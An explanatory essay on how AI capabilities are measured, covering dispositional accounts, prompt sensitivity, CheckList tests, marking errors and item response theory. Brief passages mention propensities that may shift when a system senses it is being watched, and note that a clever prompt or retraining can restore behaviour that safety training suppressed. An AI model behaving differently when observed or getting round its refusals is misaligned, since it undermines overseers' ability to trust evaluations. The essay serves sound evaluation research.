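# Mapping the conditions under which an AI capability appears

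## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

Evaluations of AI systems are tests that developers, researchers and governments run to learn what a system can do and how it is likely to behave. The system is usually a large language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the result is usually a percentage. Companies publish these percentages when they release a model. Some regulators and developers require further precautions when a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold.

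A model may fail a question in one wording and answer it in another, or fail a calculation until it has a program for running code. Some evaluators therefore hold the system fixed, vary one condition, and record where the system starts and stops succeeding. The conclusions they can draw depend on what it means to say that a system can do something, and that meaning is not obvious.

### Two models that score 60%

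Suppose two models each score 60% on a test of 100 tasks, with ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty. One model, Step, solves every task up to level six and none above it. The other, Flat, solves six of the ten tasks at every level.

An accountant whose work sits at level three can give it to Step without checking the results. Flat will get four jobs in ten wrong, and since she doesn't know which four, she has to check them all. A regulator who fears some harmful task at level nine should worry more about Flat, which succeeds more often than not, than about Step, which is no help to a criminal at that level. Retries widen the gap between these two assessments of Flat. If each attempt at a task independently has a 60% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, about 99%, while the probability that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, about 8%.

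| | Step | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole test | 60% | 60% |
| One attempt at a level-three task | 100% | 60% |
| Five successes in five attempts, level three | 100% | 8% |
| One attempt at a level-nine task | 0% | 60% |
| At least one success in five attempts, level nine | 0% | 99% |

The assumption that attempts are independent may not hold. Flat may solve the same six tasks every time because they share some feature unrelated to difficulty. In that case, retrying would gain nothing, and Flat's success would depend on a condition that nobody has varied yet.

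Step and Flat tie only because of how many tasks there are at each level. Without levels seven to ten, Step would score 100% and Flat 60%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) generalises this by treating a benchmark as a set of weights along a scale of difficulty, so the same two models can look nearly tied or clearly different depending on the weights.

Real systems fall between Step and Flat. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. All ten solved 285, and none solved 51. Human raters had estimated that 49% of the 285 would take under fifteen minutes and that none would take over four hours. They had estimated that 33% of the 51 unsolved tasks would take over an hour, as one would expect of Step, but also that 14% would take under fifteen minutes, which one would not expect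 of Step.

Models with nearly equal average scores can also differ in reliability. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, put each question to more than twenty models in several equivalent wordings and recorded the share of wordings that each model answered correctly. They compared 118 pairs of models whose averages differed by at most two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model did better when a single correct answer across five wordings was enough, and the other did better when all five had to be correct. Most of these reversals were small, and the gap exceeded two points under both criteria in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between two versions of Meta's Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama-3 8B was 10 points ahead of Llama-3.1 8B when every answer had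 to be correct and 9.3 points behind when one was enough.

### Capability, performance and propensity

Performance is what a system is observed to do on particular tasks under particular conditions. Capability is what the system would do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has yet created them. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's contrast between competence and performance in linguistics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a system has a capacity. Its example is a false-belief test, which checks whether the subject can keep track of someone else's mistaken belief. A model that has learned only to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

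Propensity is how likely a system is to do something when circumstances give it a reason to. A model may be able to write a persuasive lie but rarely do so. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that propensities also need different mathematics. In the standard mathematical models, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. For example, a system might be offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so only a moderately cautious system picks the best option. The researchers therefore model success as high when a propensity is within a certain range and lower on either side of it. Across six families of models, capability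 and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

A single failure, then, may come from a lack of ability or from a contrary inclination, and it may also come from the conditions of the test. A condition is anything outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that can change success. Evaluators can vary:

- the demands of the task, such as its length, the number of steps or the specialist knowledge it takes;
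- the prompt, including its wording, any worked examples and any instruction to reason step by step;
- the tools and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting step by step;
- the token budget, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model may read and write during one attempt;
- the user, who may or may not know enough to ask well and to catch mistakes.

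Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to bring out the best performance a model can reach, using prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. Further training does not strictly belong with the other methods, because it alters the model's weights, but in practice evaluators use a little of it to find out what a model could already nearly do.

The way answers are marked can also change a score, even when the model's output stays the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that configuration choices alone changed scores substantially. In one of its examples, "accuracy" is calculated over every question in one task but only over the valid answers in another.

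### Capability as a disposition

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, hold that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain circumstances. Fragility is the standard example, since a wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is hitting it. Dispositions come in degrees and can be compared between objects that never underwent the same test. They also have a causal basis: a glass breaks because of something about the glass and something about the blow.

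Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given contextual properties π and system properties θ. For a capability, the relevant contextual properties are the demands of the task. For a propensity, they are the incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or whether the system has signs that someone is watching.

In this notation Step and Flat are simply two curves. Let π be the difficulty level. Step's curve is at 1 up to level six and at 0 beyond; Flat's is at 0.6 throughout. A benchmark score is a weighted average of the curve,

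score = Σ w(π) · p(v | π, θ),

where w(π) is the share of the test's tasks at level π. The curve belongs to the system and the weights belong to whoever assembled the test, and nobody can work back from the one number to the curve.

To recover the curve, Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps. First, the evaluator defines the system, which may be the bare model, the model with its standing instructions and safety filters, or the whole product. A glass in a padded box may survive a fall, but the glass itself is still fragile. Second, the evaluator hypothesizes which conditions matter. For arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum involves. Third, the evaluator measures those properties independently of any results. Otherwise "difficult" just means "what the systems got wrong". Voudouris and colleagues make this criticism of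 much use of item response theory, a statistical method that infers the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Fourth, the evaluator varies the properties systematically, with repeated attempts, and maps them to the probability of success. The result is a curve, or a surface if there are several conditions. It can show, for example, the greatest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds.

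They contrast this with a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. They compare the score to taking the temperature of a cup of tea with no theory of thermal expansion. You collect some glass tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate, your hand and a friend's hand. You dip them all in and check whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether either of you flinches. Five of the eight indicators respond, so you report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would get a higher number, but a different collection of indicators would give a different number for the same tea, and none of these numbers supports a statement about temperatures outside the range the indicators happened to cover.

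The analogy is good, but it slightly understates how useful benchmarks are. You could usually use the same eight indicators to find out which of two cups was hotter, and many buyers of AI systems want to make that kind of comparison.

The indicators could not extrapolate, which matters to Voudouris and colleagues because some tasks are too dangerous to test directly. Engineers estimate the strength of a beam without breaking it, and an evaluator might likewise vary demands across harmless tasks that share their structure with a forbidden one. The researchers admit that finding the shared structure is the hard part. Step illustrates a further worry, since an evaluator who stopped at level six would have seen a flat line at 100%, with no sign of the sharp drop that followed.

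Hypotheses about difficulty also fail. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators sorted 406 questions on Indian financial regulation into easy, medium and hard by the number of reasoning steps each required. Accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard for only three of twelve models. This is useful evidence that the labels predicted accuracy poorly, and it was possible only because the annotators had assigned the labels without looking at the models' answers.

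### What a model would do if it tried

In an older philosophical tradition, saying that a person can do something means that she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this to machines in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where saying that a model can do X means that it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition.

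Harding and Sharadin include trying in their account to rule out coincidental success. They think most practitioners use a simpler definition, on which a model can do X if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably does X. But a model instructed to reply "57" to every question will correctly answer 23 + 34 without doing any addition. Memorisation is a more common example. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs, so a high score on the set was weak evidence of causal reasoning.

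An output counts as an attempt at X when the best explanation of it is that it aims at X. "Trying" in this sense doesn't imply desire or will. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for an attempt is that the output should change when the evaluator alters something relevant to X and stay the same when she alters something irrelevant. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, but the same answer if the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to say "57" fails the test because its answer doesn't change when 23 becomes 24. A model can try to add and still get the sum wrong.

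The evaluator then puts many questions to the model under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt, and calculates the success rate among the rest. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis handles refusals well. Safety training can make a model decline to write hate speech in nearly every setting, but on their analysis it mostly affects how often the model tries. The model would still succeed if it tried, which is why a clever prompt or a little retraining can bring the behaviour back. A filter that blocks the output changes even less, since the model inside the filtered product keeps the ability even though the product lacks it in use.

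The analysis has problems in edge cases, and its proponents concede some of them. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could bring out an attempt, it would seem natural to say that the model had lost the ability, yet the conditional might still be true. For translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes for the other half of the test. Discarding outputs where the model didn't try can also mislead. If Step gives up above level six and produces filler, rather than trying and failing, an evaluator who discards the filler will find that Step succeeds every time it tries. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but they don't specify how narrow is too narrow.

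Harding and Sharadin disagree with Voudouris and colleagues about the role of conditions. Harding and Sharadin define the model as its architecture and trained parameters. They treat nearly everything else as background, including the prompt, the method of sampling outputs, and the scaffold, unless the scaffold is so elaborate that it amounts to a new model. On their view, a capability stays constant when the background changes, just as a person who can spot forged vases keeps that ability in a badly lit room, and one favourable set of conditions is enough to establish it. Voudouris and colleagues define the capability as the way the model's performance depends on conditions. They treat no set of conditions as privileged, and they consider a model with tools a different subject of measurement from the same model without them.

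If a model solves some class of problems 95% of the time when it can run code and 20% of the time when it can't, Harding and Sharadin would say that it can solve them. Voudouris and colleagues would report the model with code execution and the model without it as two systems. This difference also affects how they compare models. Harding and Sharadin want each model tested under its own best conditions, because a shared prompt may handicap one of them, while Voudouris and colleagues speak of matched conditions.

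A regulator who asks whether anyone could get a dangerous result out of a model needs to know how it performs under the best conditions. A hospital that will run the model behind one fixed interface needs to know how it performs through that interface, and Harding and Sharadin allow for this with a narrower notion of ability in a particular deployment. The two accounts can be combined fairly easily by plotting success against task demands and using, at each level of demand, the best prompts, tools and budget that the people in question could actually arrange.

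### What an average is good for

Researchers still average scores across benchmarks, and they have decent reasons to. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by giving each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The fit takes a few seconds and allows comparison between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The capability number also tracked a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. The fit with the logarithm of the horizon had an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), against a median of 0.62 for the single benchmarks with enough data to check. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models, for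 example, did better than predicted on coding and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

The single number works because scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* put the median rank correlation across 17 benchmarks at 0.73, with nearly as high a correlation between different subjects (0.68) as within one (0.79). Part of this correlation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that one component explained 79.4% of the variance in scores, but release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the others, several factors did modestly better than one, though this result reversed under another family of statistical methods.

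An aggregate score is therefore most useful for comparing models of different generations and least useful to a buyer choosing between two current ones. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. The median pair differed by 1.24 points overall but by an average of 4.70 points on individual subjects. Some of that extra difference must be noise, because each subject has fewer questions than the whole benchmark, but the subject scores still matter because hardly anyone buys a model to use on every subject.

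Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that a score is never free of theory in the first place. To average is to adopt what psychologists call classical test theory, on which an observed score equals a true score plus random error:

φ = θ + ε.

The error must average out to zero and be unrelated to ability. This is a fair approximation for a tired schoolchild but a bad one for a language model, whose errors shift systematically with phrasing, settings and context, so asking more questions in the same style does not average them out. Other theories lead to different conclusions from the same answers. In Jo and Wilson's experiments, one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but a method that accounts for difficulty gave it a lower ability estimate on sarcasm, where the questions were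 easier.

They consider the obvious defence, that benchmarks are engineering tools and nobody needs a theory to use a tool. They reply that quick heuristics are legitimate, but that anyone who uses one has already decided which variation counts as signal and which as noise, and should write that decision down. This seems right, and it is milder than the position of Voudouris and colleagues, who hold that a benchmark average does not measure a capability at all. I think an average does measure a capability, though poorly, and it is often good enough for ranking systems.

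### Who chooses the conditions

There are too many conditions to map them all. Six conditions with five settings each make 15,625 combinations. Running a hundred tasks in every combination, with five attempts at each task, takes 7.8 million runs, and a prompt can be worded in far more than five ways. Jo and Wilson point out that nobody knows the true range of ways in which people phrase a question, so any procedure for generating rewordings is a modelling decision. Choosing what to vary therefore also depends on the theory they asked evaluators to declare about scores.

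Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that AI research has no mature theory of which conditions matter, but they argue that progress is possible without one. The makers of early thermometers held false theories of heat and still made progress, because their assumptions were explicit enough for others to correct. Harding and Sharadin offer a more practical rule for a system in use, which is to hold fixed whatever the user cannot change and vary the rest. A user of a chatbot on a company's website can change little more than the prompt, while someone who downloads a model's weights can change almost everything, including by training the model further. The rule therefore narrows the search least for downloadable models, whose misuse would be hardest to prevent.

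Evaluators can check whether a condition matters before they map a capability against it. Faghih and colleagues did this for wording. They asked four models the same questions in seven wordings, five times each, and compared how much the answers disagreed between wordings with how much they disagreed between repeats of the same wording. Answers disagreed more between wordings in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B contradicted itself about correctness in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. A pilot of this kind takes few resources and could rank several conditions by their effect.

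Testing one condition at a time would miss conditions that work only together. A larger token budget may not help a model until the scaffold lets it run and test its code, so an evaluator who varied only the budget would conclude that it doesn't matter. One success is enough to show that a combination works, but even a hundred failed combinations don't rule out the untested ones. "The model cannot add nine-digit numbers" therefore claims far more than any test has shown. Others can check and extend a narrower statement, such as "it failed with these three prompts and no code interpreter."

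## Changing the wording and watching for failure: behavioural test suites

Software engineers often test a program without reading its code. They choose an input, decide in advance what the program should do with it, and check whether it does. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this practice to language systems with a method called CheckList. The paper won the best-paper award at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Later work on prompts and on locating failures follows much the same pattern.

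### CheckList

The tester fills in a grid. The rows are skills that most language tasks need, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events or coping with typing errors. (Ribeiro and colleagues call these rows capabilities.) The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test changes a detail that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same.
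- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output a particular way, or at least not the opposite way.

Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, because the tester compares two outputs of the same system. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore run them on ordinary, unlabelled tweets to airlines. They started with sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral, and tested the systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in 2019.

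| Test type | Example | Correct behaviour | Microsoft failed | Google failed | Amazon failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Invariance | Swap one place name for another | No change | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." | No more positive than before | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

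The systems failed more often on longer negations. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Google's system failed 90.4% of the time and the other two failed every time.

Ribeiro and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the commercial systems, but they do for two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on labelled sentences from film reviews. BERT scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8%. Their scores were also close on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, at 91.5% and 93.9%. But BERT failed 84.8% of the "awful, but it wasn't" cases, while RoBERTa failed 7.2%.

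Some failures in the grid have more mundane causes. BERT and RoBERTa had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative", so the researchers counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Both models failed more than 95% of cases like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. The lack of a neutral label explains these failures at least as well as difficulty with negation does.

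Testers can write a template, such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", generate hundreds of cases from it, and change one word at a time. In one reading test, BERT had to name the doctor in sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is". When the woman was the doctor, it wrongly picked the man in 89.1% of cases. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman in 3.2%. With "secretary", it wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of cases where the woman was the secretary, and the woman in 60.5% of cases where the man was. BERT mostly handled the negation when the right answer fitted a stereotype, so a tester who varied only the grammar or only the names would have misdescribed the failure.

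To find out whether the method helps other people, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a version of BERT that judged whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. A third had no guidance, a third had the list of skills, and a third had the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of skills | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
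| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list alone. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 bugs means little. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment system spent five hours with CheckList and found many bugs they had not known about, although they already had an in-house benchmark for negation.

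### Prompt wording and format

A general-purpose language model takes instructions in ordinary language, so their layout and wording are further details that should not matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran what amounts to a very large invariance test on layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar of prompt formats that varied capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label such as "Passage:", and the numbering of options, then tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks.

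The median gap between a task's best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for Meta's Llama-2-13B. Changing the format could also reverse which model did better. In 14% of cases where either Llama-2-13B or the 70B version led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so the researchers could not recommend one format for all of them.

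*State of What Art?* (2024) tested changes in wording rather than layout, and found that simply rephrasing the instructions could drastically change both a model's score and its rank. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, gives the scale of the experiment as 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. A language model wrote the paraphrases for two of the benchmarks. Human checkers rejected 649 of these 5,044 paraphrases as incorrect, so without that check about one in eight would have given the wrong instruction.

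*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced a method that runs only a sample of the combinations of prompt and question, then estimates the rest from patterns in the results. On MMLU, it could estimate the spread of scores over 100 prompts with as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. An evaluator can then report the score for the median prompt, or for a bad one, instead of for whichever prompt they tried first.

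### How much of the effect comes from marking

A marking program may look for a letter at the end of an answer. If a new prompt leads the model to give the letter first and then explain it, the score can fall even though the answers are just as good.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how often this happens. They gave seven models twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks and marked the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple choice compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. In the alternative, a second language model read the written answer and judged whether it matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. With the judge model, the standard deviation was half a point.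 The average correlation between different prompts' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the conventional marking program already recognises equivalent algebraic expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

The headline figures of Sclar and colleagues are also based on comparing probabilities. Their other method, matching the opening words of the output, produced even larger gaps. Some of the 76 points may therefore come from how the outputs were marked, but finding out how many would require re-marking the old outputs with a judge.

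Marking errors can be very large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports a model that scored 0.3% when its output had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the extraction program failed on 21.2% of one 70-billion-parameter model's answers to GPQA, a difficult science test, but on only 0.1% of its answers to ARC-Challenge, which made GPQA look harder than it was. The error can also grow with the condition being studied. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. With five examples, Llama 3.3 70B's true performance fell by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and faulty parsing lowered its measured score by about another 0.53.

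Even careful researchers make scoring mistakes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last option mentioned anywhere in a response as the model's answer. It penalised any model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong, and it produced a false gain of 29.8 points for a retrained model. Scoring problems also affect strong models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test on linguistics problems, better parsing raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

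An answer in the wrong format is a failure for a company whose software has to read it, but it matters much less to a person reading the screen. Evaluators can serve both by separately reporting the share of answers that software can't read, as *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* recommends.

Better marking does not remove all the sensitivity, either. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark the answers to 300 questions under all twelve prompts. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others. Average scores stayed level because the gains and losses cancelled out. Across four models, Sadrieh found that on average 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the particular pairing of prompt and example, which a search for the best overall prompt would not remove.

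### Whether newer models are still sensitive

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three very different prompts. One simply asked for the answer, another assigned the model the role of an expert tutor and prescribed a method, and the third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores so close to 100% cannot vary much, but two small models that scored between 56% and 64% also varied by less than two points. One of these had seemed very sensitive to the prompt on a shorter test of 77 questions, where its score ranged from 53.2% to 70.1%, but the effect disappeared in the larger set.

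Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions themselves in *Brittlebench* and got less reassuring results. They added typing errors, stray punctuation and irrelevant context, deleted minor words, and paraphrased. The table gives the average drop in score, in percentage points, across six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Word-level damage | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
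|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt,

where V_item measures how much the average success rate differs between questions, and V_prompt measures how much results differ between versions of the same question. Take Flat, the imaginary model that solves 60% of tasks at every level. Its total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it solves the same tasks in every version, all of that is V_item. If it succeeds at random 60% of the time, nearly all of it is V_prompt, even though the wording has no influence. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once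 and could not separate wording from chance, so they treat V_prompt as an upper limit. It made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

The difference between these results probably has more to do with the kind of change than with how much the models reasoned. Ku altered the instructions and left the questions intact. Ku also let the models reason at length, while Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the average loss from word-level damage shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

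The newest models look steadier when only the wording changes. *CombEval* (2026) posed counting problems in two equivalent wordings and gave credit only when a model solved both. GPT-5.5 scored just 0.76% lower on this measure than on the original wording alone. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost more, although their average scores on the two wordings were about the same.

### Finding the failing region

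To trace a failure to particular conditions, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) sorts test items by the information available to the model, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. A capability slice is a group of items that match on all four. It is narrower than a benchmark, and results on it depend less on luck than the result on a single item.

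In Li and colleagues' first case, extra training had improved a model on nearly every benchmark but cut its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from about 47 to 25. They found that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, although the low score had suggested that the training had damaged its reasoning. The training code had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. When they restored it and kept the same training data, the score rose to 66.

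Their second case was a real weakness in competition mathematics. The model did worst on certain combinations of operations, such as tracking constraints while handling boundary cases, and some combinations were harder than their parts would predict. Li and colleagues trained it on examples chosen to match these weaknesses. Before the training, given 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved two of the 30 problems (6.67%) in one year's competition and none of the 30 in the next. Afterwards it solved eight (26.67%) in each. The result is encouraging, but the gain is only six problems in the first competition and eight in the second.

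Slicing compares different questions. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, keep the question the same and change what the model knows on the way to the answer. They studied twelve multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text. A model that puts photographs from several cameras in the wrong order may be unable to reason about time, or it may have misjudged where a camera stood. Hu and colleagues broke ten tasks into 46 steps and drew a diagram of which steps depend on which. For each step with prerequisites they measured success in three ways:

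- natural capability (NC), with no help;
- intrinsic capability (IC), with the correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt;
- resilience capability (RC), with wrong answers to the earlier steps in the prompt.

A large gap between IC and NC suggests that the model can do the step but fails at something earlier, while a low IC suggests that the step itself is the problem.

| Type of step | NC | IC | Share of errors removed |
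|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 51% |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive reasoning | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

Cognitive reasoning comes second when the model has the right inputs, although it looks weakest in the NC column. A larger share of the errors in reasoning about space and time comes from the reasoning steps themselves.

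Hu and colleagues also supplied one earlier answer at a time and calculated the share of final failures that it repaired. In one task, a single answer raised the success rate from 0.27 to 0.65, which repaired (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 52%, of the failures. Overall, the most useful single answer achieved 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. It was rarely the answer to the step that the model got wrong most often, so an engineer who repairs the weakest component first will often miss the most useful repair. In tasks with many interdependent steps, fixing the least accurate step achieved 36% of the full gain, while fixing the most useful one achieved 76%.

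In the RC results, wrong answers to earlier steps hurt all twelve models on perception and spatial reasoning but helped ten of the twelve on cognitive reasoning. If even wrong answers help, some of the gain from correct ones probably comes from seeing the task broken into steps. The 54% in the table may therefore overstate how many cognitive errors began with an earlier mistake. The comparison is also uneven, because correct spatial answers came with boxes or paths drawn on the image, while wrong ones came only as text.

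### What a passed suite establishes

All these methods test only conditions that somebody thought of. In the CheckList study, people without the list covered fewer than half as many skills as people who had it. Microsoft's engineers thought of cases that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, including hashtags like "#IHateYou". Hu and colleagues can trace a failure only to a step in their diagram.

If a system passes all 198 cases generated from one template, and those cases are a random sample of what the template can produce, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that template is below 1.5%. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of sentences. It is also hard to estimate from a failed test how often the system will make errors in use, because a system that always fails on "awful, but it wasn't" may make few mistakes if its users rarely write that way.

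Some early evidence suggests that results on slices carry over to new data. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) trained 100 copies of BERT on reviews of home and kitchen products. The copies differed only in their random starting point and had similar accuracy on those reviews. The researchers tried to predict each copy's accuracy on ten other kinds of review, such as films and television. Adding scores on eight slices, including negation and comparison, significantly improved the predictions for five of the ten. Random slices did not help. The improvement tended to be greater for reviews that were less like the training data, where a buyer would most want it. But one "negation" slice included every review containing "not" or "n't", more than half the data, so its score added little information beyond overall accuracy. The study also compared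 near-identical models, which is easier than predicting how a new model will behave.

Later results suggest that how well findings carry over to new tasks depends heavily on how similar those tasks are to the old ones. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), small subsets of a benchmark predicted comparisons between models almost as well on new questions from the same benchmark as on the original ones. But *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's success on some prediction tasks in a domain was weak evidence of how it would do on others in that domain. Slices group tasks by kind and usually don't rate how much of an ability each task demands, so they don't help much in extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones.

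How a model solves a problem may be more informative than the fact that it solves it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a judge model compare a new model's correct solutions with those of older models, on problems that the three best earlier models had all solved. The researchers used these comparisons to predict the new model's ability on harder problems. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a weak baseline, which assumed that every new model was as good as the average older one. In mathematics and science, the method did not beat this baseline in four of ten half-year periods. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, when a correct prediction would have been most useful.

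## Rating what each task demands: the ADeLe profiles

An evaluator needs a scale of difficulty to predict from easy tasks how a system will do on hard ones. Psychologists and school examiners build such scales with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. AI researchers also use it, but it suits language models less well than people. A newer method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), replaces the estimated difficulties with ratings of what each question requires, made without looking at any system's answers.

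### Item response theory

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

With an ability of 2 and a difficulty of 1, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 27% when ability is one unit below difficulty. Fuller versions of the model give each question its own slope and a minimum success rate to account for lucky guesses.

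A computer estimates θ and b by searching for the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. Since only the difference θ − b matters, the zero point is arbitrary, and statisticians often put it at the average test-taker. Adding stronger models to the table then lowers every older model's estimated ability, even though those models haven't changed. That shift would be harmless by itself, like switching from kelvins to degrees Celsius.

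The estimates are even less reliable when systems fail in different ways. Suppose one question asks for an obscure date and another for a long calculation. Large older models answer the first correctly but get the second wrong, and small models trained to reason do the reverse. If an evaluator tests eight large models and two small ones, 80% will get the date right and 20% the calculation, so she will conclude that the calculation is much harder. If she tests two large models and eight small ones, she will conclude the opposite.

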